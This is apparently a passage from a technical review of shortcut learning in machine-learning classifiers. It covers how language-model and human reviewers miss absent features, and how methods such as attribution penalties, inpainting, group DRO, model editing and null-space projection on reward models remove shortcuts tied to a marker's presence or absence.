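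Auditors can also combine several methods, but they first need to know how often each one raises a false alarm. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detectors that look for traces of a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, in a model's internal representation. Three detectors reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that had no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of twelve detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. The artificial data had two groups shifted in opposite directions, so it made no difference which group counted as having the attribute.

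### Language models as reviewers

UNMASK relies on a language model to suggest what to look for, so it matters whether such models can detect absences. AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues) gave 14 models from 2025 or earlier the original and edited versions of poems, number sequences and code changes, and tested whether they could identify the missing parts. The F1 score combines the share of missing parts a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on code.

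The models were worse at identifying missing lines when fewer were missing. Letting models reason before answering raised the score by only 7.9% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each part of its input to other parts, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, the score rose by 35.7% on average.

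Fox and colleagues found that newer language models still have this weakness when they check clinical notes against transcripts. The gap remained when they switched to a judge from Google's Gemini family, with two of their designs ranking 95% and 96% of pairs correctly when something had been added or altered, but only 55% and 68% when something had been left out.

In practice, a reviewer sees one note and has no correct version to compare it with. At a false-alarm rate below 10%, the best of the eight original designs that scored notes flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, which is no better than chance. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not make the reviewers usable.

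Dividing the task into smaller questions worked better. In one version, a language model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, a second step grades their importance, and a third checks whether each fact is in the note. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to list and check the facts, and let it reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

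Most of the improvement came from asking about each fact separately. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary reviewer the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked 63% of omission pairs correctly, compared with 57% without the list. Separate answers for each fact raised this to 79%. The system still missed every omission where the note repeated the fact elsewhere. It was also worse than the ordinary reviewers at detecting added or altered content, because a made-up statement doesn't remove any listed fact from the note. On real notes from commercial products, the false-alarm rates rose to 22% for the first version and 44% for the second, although some of those alarms may have been correct.

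A list of facts helps a reviewer in the same way that knowing the marker helps an auditor, because both can then check for something specific. Otherwise, this is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. A reviewer has some reason to expect a fact that matters to the reader of a note, whereas a missing patch has no medical meaning. To find the patch shortcut, a reviewer would also have to compare many photographs instead of examining one document.

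The shortcut may be easier to find when some of the images contain the marker, because the reviewer doesn't have to notice an absence. A language model given a mixture of training photographs could identify coloured patches in some of them, and software could then test both the patch and its absence. If the model were given only false alarms on moles without patches, it would have no patch to identify.

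### Human reviewers

People and animals also find it harder to learn from a missing feature than from a present one, a difference psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. In *Discrimination learning with the distinctive feature on positive or negative trials* (1970), Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that differed only in one small feature. Pecking brought food to some birds when the feature was present and to others when it was missing. The first group learned to peck at the right display, while birds in the second group often kept pecking at both.

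One explanation is that the birds peck at the part of the display that best predicts food. When the feature signals food, they peck at it and have nothing to peck at when it is gone. When its absence signals food, they can only peck at parts that both displays share.

In *The feature-positive effect in adult human subjects* (1980), Newman, Wolff and Hearst found the same effect in people. Participants had to work out from feedback what distinguished correct patterns from incorrect ones. They found the rule much more easily when the distinguishing feature appeared in the correct patterns than when it appeared in the incorrect ones, although both tasks contain the same information.

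An engineer looking for what false alarms have in common has a harder task when the images share a missing patch. It may help to look instead at what the correctly classified benign images contain, though this is an inference from the experiments. People can sometimes notice an absence without making this comparison. The radiologist noticed that the patients with missed pneumothoraces had no drains, for example, but radiologists know drains well and know which patients usually have them.

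In one study, however, doctors often failed to correct errors in AI drafts. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the replies contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to correct it adequately, and that 35–45% sent a faulty draft unedited.

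Only five to seven of the 20 physicians therefore dealt with any given error. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes, and suggest that the gap they found may be characteristic of language models rather than of reviewing in general. The study is too small to establish this. If five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could be from about 11% to 47%, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference between the two kinds of error.

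The two lines of research are also compatible because their tasks differ. Participants in the learning experiments had to discover which feature mattered, whereas a physician already knows that a reply about a dangerous symptom should tell the patient to seek care. Someone auditing a classifier for an unknown shortcut is more like the participants, with no prior reason to expect a coloured patch in the picture.

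## Removing the shortcut without leaving half of it behind

After an audit identifies the marker, a correction can stop the model from responding to it but leave the effect of its absence in place. Take the logistic regression f = b + wx for the skin archive, where the only input, x, is 1 if the image contains a patch and 0 if it doesn't. If an engineer sets w to zero, a patch no longer changes the score, but the bias b stays at −1.42, which includes the 0.63 that the model learned from missing patches. The model now gives every image a 19.5% chance of malignancy, although only 11.5% of the images are malignant.

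This model no longer has a shortcut by the definition used so far, because adding or erasing a patch doesn't change its score. But patients without a patch still get the same inflated score. A complete repair also has to bring b back to −2.04, which takes retraining or at least a new threshold.

### Penalising the patch's attribution

An *attribution penalty* is an extra term in the training loss that grows with the attribution of pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, Heo and colleagues give its general form as

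loss = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ ‖IS(x) ⊙ m‖².

Here ℓ measures the error on each image, IS(x) is the importance of each pixel, and the mask m is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An image without a patch has no region to mark. In the version that Hesse and colleagues use, the penalty for one image is

2λ · |A(x, t) P(x)| / (|P(x)| + 10⁻⁵),

where A(x, t) is the attribution for the correct label t and P(x) is the mask of the patch. Without a patch, P(x) is zero everywhere, so the penalty is zero however much the model relies on the patch being missing. When only benign images have patches, the penalty therefore acts only on the benign output. Hesse and colleagues' remedy is to add non-target attribution, so that the penalty also covers the malignant output t′ on the same images:

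λ · (|A(x, t) P(x)| + |A(x, t′) P(x)|) / (|P(x)| + 10⁻⁵).

They compared the two penalties on their synthetic skin data, with 1,168 training images split equally between the labels. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
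| Penalty on the correct label's output | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalty on both outputs | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Unbiased training data | – | 0.84 | 0.77 | – | 0.81 |

The usual penalty corrected most of the false alarms on patch-free moles, but the model still missed 83% of the cancers with a patch. Penalising both outputs raised accuracy on those images from 0.17 to 0.43, far more than the variation between runs. Accuracy on patch-free images rose from 0.77 to 0.81, not much more than that variation.

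Heat maps of the two corrected models would have looked almost the same. On images with the same bias as the training data, the patch's share of attribution was 0.40 without a penalty, 0.08 with the usual penalty and 0.07 with both penalties.

### Did the penalty miss an absence, or an output?

Hesse and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty taught the model to ignore the patch when predicting "benign", but not to ignore its absence when predicting "malignant". Put more simply, with two outputs, only the difference between the raw scores decides the prediction. The penalty discourages the model from raising the benign score when a patch appears, but not from lowering the malignant score instead. Because the patch still predicts the label perfectly in the training data, training can still reduce the loss by moving the shortcut to the unpenalized output.

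Both descriptions are correct. A patch that lowers the raw malignant score meets the first half of the definition of an absence-based shortcut for "malignant". But the shortcut ended up there because of which output the penalty was applied to, and a different network design would have prevented it.

Suppose the model has a single score f, where a high score means malignant and −f serves as the benign score. The attributions for the two labels then differ only in sign, so penalizing both gives λ(|A| + |A|) = 2λ|A|, which is the usual penalty with λ doubled. Hesse and colleagues did not train a single-output model, but their formulas imply that it could not have produced the gap between 0.17 and 0.43. Computing attributions for the two probabilities would have the same effect, because the probabilities sum to one.

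Some ways of combining outputs don't work. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) begins with a penalty on the slope of the summed raw scores. If a patch adds two points to "benign" and takes two from "malignant", the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero, even though the difference between the scores has changed by four points. The paper replaces this penalty, for reasons other than this cancellation, with one that pushes the network's internal activations under the mask towards zero. Those activations feed both outputs, so the new penalty covers both.

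Penalising both outputs still gives a poor result. The model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 43% of those with one, whereas a model that ignored patches would do about equally well on both. Hesse and colleagues note that its average accuracy of 0.81 on patch-free images matches the model trained on unbiased data. But the corrected model was less accurate on benign images (0.74 against 0.84) and more accurate on malignant ones (0.88 against 0.77). It still leaned towards "malignant" when the patch was missing, as would be expected if it still treated absence as some evidence, though the variation between runs makes this uncertain. The researchers also chose λ by testing on unbiased data, which someone with only a biased archive would not have.

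In a repeat where only half of the training images had the bias, average accuracy on patch-free images was 0.82 to 0.83 with either penalty or none. The second penalty helped only when the test put patches on the malignant images instead of the benign ones, raising the average from 0.46 to 0.64. On that same test, a vision transformer scored 0.16 without a penalty, 0.56 with the usual one and 0.60 with both, so the usual penalty accounted for most of the gain.

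### Penalties on the real archive

Heo and colleagues tested several corrections on the real archive, including one that changes the marked pixels instead of penalising their attribution. It trains the model on

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y),

where ε is the most damaging change to the marked pixels within a set limit, and α weights the second term.

They prefer this because a penalty on slopes acts only near the training images. Suppose a patch detector gives its full output for any clearly visible patch and none for bare skin. The slope is zero in both cases, so the penalty is zero too, even if the patch lowers the malignant score by three points. Heo and colleagues prove for a simpler kind of model that the slope penalty works across all inputs only if the model is very smooth, which can reduce accuracy.

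| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Slope penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The corrections mark only pixels in patched images, yet they changed accuracy mainly on images without patches. The model raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers, which would be expected if it had lost a rule that a missing patch suggests malignancy. A general shift towards predicting "benign" could also produce this pattern. Average accuracy over the two patch-free groups was 67.8% without correction, 65.2% with the slope penalty, and 70.0% with the combined method.

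Bekkemoen and Langseth found a similar trade-off on the archive. Their correction lowered the share of cancers the model caught from 90.4% to 79.8%, but raised accuracy on patch-free images from 70.2% to 72.1%. The archive has no malignant images with patches, so neither study could measure accuracy on that group, where Hesse and colleagues found the worst failures.

### Erasing the marker or adding it to every class

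Changing the training data can remove both rules at once. If no image has a patch, or if the same share of images under each label has one, a missing patch has a likelihood ratio of 1. In the archive, the second option would mean adding patches to 46.5% of the malignant images.

The two approaches differ in how they prepare a model for patches that appear later. Training without patches teaches the model nothing about them, while training with patches under both labels teaches it that they don't matter. Adding a patch to every image would be a mistake, though, because the model would then get no training on images without one.

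Nauta and colleagues chose to erase the patches. They trained an inpainting network, which fills holes in a picture, on patch-free skin images so that it could generate only skin. Their masks did not always cover the whole patch, and the network could have restored a patch from its remaining edge, so they enlarged the masks. They then retrained the classifier on the edited images.

| Effect of the edit | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
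|---|---|---|
| Benign images that change class when the patch is erased | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Malignant images that change class when a patch is inserted | 69.5% | 33.5% |
| Sensitivity with a patch inserted | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The retrained classifier recognised 83.9% of the malignant lesions before patches were inserted, so a patch still made it miss about a third of them. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions were unreliable because patches had become unfamiliar to it.

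Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. The predicted probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of the images, whereas a merely confusing object might raise some scores and lower others. Nauta and colleagues retrained only the final layers of a network that had learned its features from everyday photographs. Those features may respond to a bright patch in a way that the final layers associate with harmless moles. Training on malignant images with inserted patches would address either cause, but the team did not try it.

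### Generated edits and an adversarial lens

Inpainting needs a mask for every marker, but the diffusion method in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* needs only images labelled as having the marker or not. It redraws the image in steps, while a classifier trained to recognise the marker steers the result towards "no chest drain" or "chest drain". At each step, it compares the new image with the original and restores the areas that have changed little, which confines the edit to a small region. It edited 1,000 small photographs of faces in 46 minutes, while the method it builds on took more than 12 hours. This makes editing a whole training set more practical.

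The researchers used these edits to detect shortcuts and only suggest adding them to the training data. To reduce the risk that an edit also changes signs of the disease, they trained the classifier that steers the edits on images from patients with the disease only.

Both methods require someone to know the marker. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, a paper that shares several researchers with the study of silence in fake speech, tried to remove markers without identifying them. They put a small network, which they call a lens, in front of the classifier and trained it to make the classifier fail. One part of the lens, A, chooses where to change the image I, and another, R, supplies the replacement:

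I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I.

A penalty limits the area that the lens can change. It can therefore repaint a small logo but not a whole bird.

In one experiment, researchers added a logo to greyscale photographs of geese and pelicans and tested the classifier on photographs without logos. Accuracy was 51.9% without the lens and 74.1% with it, compared with 78.9% for a classifier trained on clean photographs. If only one species had the logo in training, we would expect accuracy of about 51.9% from a classifier that assigned every logo-free bird to the other species. Once the lens erases the logos, neither species has one, so the absence of a logo no longer separates them.

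The lens worked less well on a watermark that covered the whole picture, raising accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%. Müller and colleagues leave larger cues, such as backgrounds, to future work. Because they tested only clean images, their results don't show what happens when a logo appears on the wrong bird.

### Balancing the groups

Some methods leave the inputs alone and change how much each group of examples counts in training. The groups are the four cells of marker against label. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises the average loss of the worst group,

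min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. During training, groups with a high loss gain weight. *Last-layer retraining* starts from an ordinary trained network, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. The idea is that the network has usually learned the true features as well as the marker, and only weights them badly.

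Both methods treat the marker's presence and absence alike because the four groups are the same whether one records presence or absence, as in an audit. In a balanced set, half of each label's images have the marker, so neither its presence nor its absence carries information about the label. Retraining the last layer also resets its bias, which removes absence-based evidence stored there.

The researchers used the diffusion edits to test balancing. They trained classifiers on X-rays in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the marker, and the 50% set was fully balanced. They then edited test images and measured the average change in the predicted probability of disease. The pacemaker columns show results for an enlarged heart, and the drain columns show results for pneumothorax.

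| Diseased patients with the marker | Pacemaker erased | Pacemaker added | Drain erased | Drain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

With balanced data, neither edit had a consistent effect. The small effect of erasing drains in the other rows is less informative because the drain edits were weak. On average, they changed a drain detector's confidence by only 0.22, while the pacemaker edits changed a pacemaker detector's confidence by 0.76.

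This approach fails when one of the groups is empty. The skin archive has no malignant images with a patch, so only three of the four groups contain images. If each of the three gets a third of the weight, half of the benign weight falls on images without a patch, as does all of the malignant weight. The likelihood ratio of a missing patch is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, slightly higher than the 1.87 in the unbalanced archive.

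Group DRO would probably avoid that outcome. Patched benign images are the easiest group, so it would give them little weight and train mostly on patch-free images, where a missing patch carries no information. This could weaken the rule "no patch, therefore malignant". But training would not penalise the rule "patch, therefore benign", because there are no malignant images with patches. In Heo and colleagues' tests on the archive, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group only from 55.9% to 58.5%, while average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 66.6%. They note that group methods assume enough examples in every group, which medical data often lack.

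### Cancelling the response in a trained model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some methods alter a finished model directly. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) change the weights of the layer most responsible for the shortcut. They take an image with a patch and a copy with the patch removed by hand, and adjust the weights so that the image with the patch produces the same activations as the clean copy, with as little effect as possible on other inputs.

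With ten cleaned skin images, this reduced the accuracy gap between patched and patch-free images from 26 percentage points to 1.5. The gap narrowed because accuracy on patched images fell from 87.5% to 62.5%, while accuracy on patch-free images hardly changed (from 61.5% to 61.0%).

This edit resembles setting w to zero and leaving b unchanged. It makes the model treat patched images as patch-free, so any effect a missing patch has on the model's prediction now applies to every image. The figures don't show how large that effect is, because the patch-free images may be harder to classify for other reasons. Yang and colleagues did not report a test on malignant images with inserted patches.

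For reward models, the leftover constant does no harm, because only differences between scores matter. Fein and colleagues corrected the bias against hedges with *null-space projection*. They took the reward model's last internal activity h for answers with a hedge and for the same answers without one, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the direction p. They then replaced h with

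h − (pᵀh)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p.

The score is vᵀh, a weighted sum of the entries of h. If a hedge adds kp to h, it changes the score by k · vᵀp before the projection and by zero afterwards. Recording missing hedges instead would give −p, but the component that the projection removes, (pᵀh)p, is the same for p and −p. The projection therefore removes both the penalty for a hedge and the bonus for leaving it out.

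The same operation can correct opposite biases. DeBERTa favoured padded mathematical solutions, and a projection for length reduced how often it chose a padded correct solution over a wrong one from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its 45.8% for concise solutions. The AllenAI model had penalised padding, and the same operation raised its rate from 56.2% to 75.5%.

The next table shows results for the reward models after the projection for hedges. The accuracy loss is an average over four datasets, and the other columns are for MMLU. A negative loss means that hedged correct answers did slightly better than direct ones.

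| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Direct correct answer beats hedged one, if the model ranks plain answers correctly | The same, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −3.6 points | 48.9% | 58.3% | 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −1.5 points | 82.9% | 62.7% | 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.8 points | 69.7% | 69.6% | 49.7% |
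| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.5 points | 80.4% | 75.1% | 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.8 points | 47.1% | 65.4% | 33.7% |

Before the projection, the models lost between 9.4 and 30.6 points. After it, their preference for direct answers depends much more on whether they can identify the right one, as it should. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. However, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from scoring the hedged wrong answer higher 2.9% of the time to doing so 82.9% of the time. Removing only the effect of the hedge should have given about 50%, so the projection sometimes overcorrects.

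Projection can also remove useful information. For stated confidence levels, a full projection raised the correlation between preferring "high" and identifying the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of the component kept the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. The method failed on reward models that favour answers agreeing with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on the corrected scores, so they did not test whether language models trained this way would keep more of their hedges.

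### What one has to know about the marker

The methods differ in how much they require someone to know.

| Method | Knowledge of the marker | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalty | Its position in each image | Training images with the marker |
| Erasing by inpainting | Its position, and what would be there without it | Marker-free images to train the inpainting network |
| Adding it to every class | Its appearance and its frequency under each label | Copies of the marker to insert |
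| Diffusion edits | Whether each image has it | Enough images with and without it to train a classifier |
| Adversarial lens | Its approximate size | Training images with the marker |
| Model editing | How to remove it by hand | A few pairs of original and cleaned images |
| Group DRO, last-layer retraining | Whether each example has it | Examples of every combination of marker and label |
| Null-space projection | A wording that adds it | Pairs of texts with and without it |

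Trimming silence from speech is unusually easy because it requires only a loudness threshold. Every method except the lens requires someone to have already identified the marker. None of the methods requires knowing whether the model relies on the marker's presence or absence, as long as an attribution penalty covers every output and someone rechecks the decision threshold after editing a classifier.
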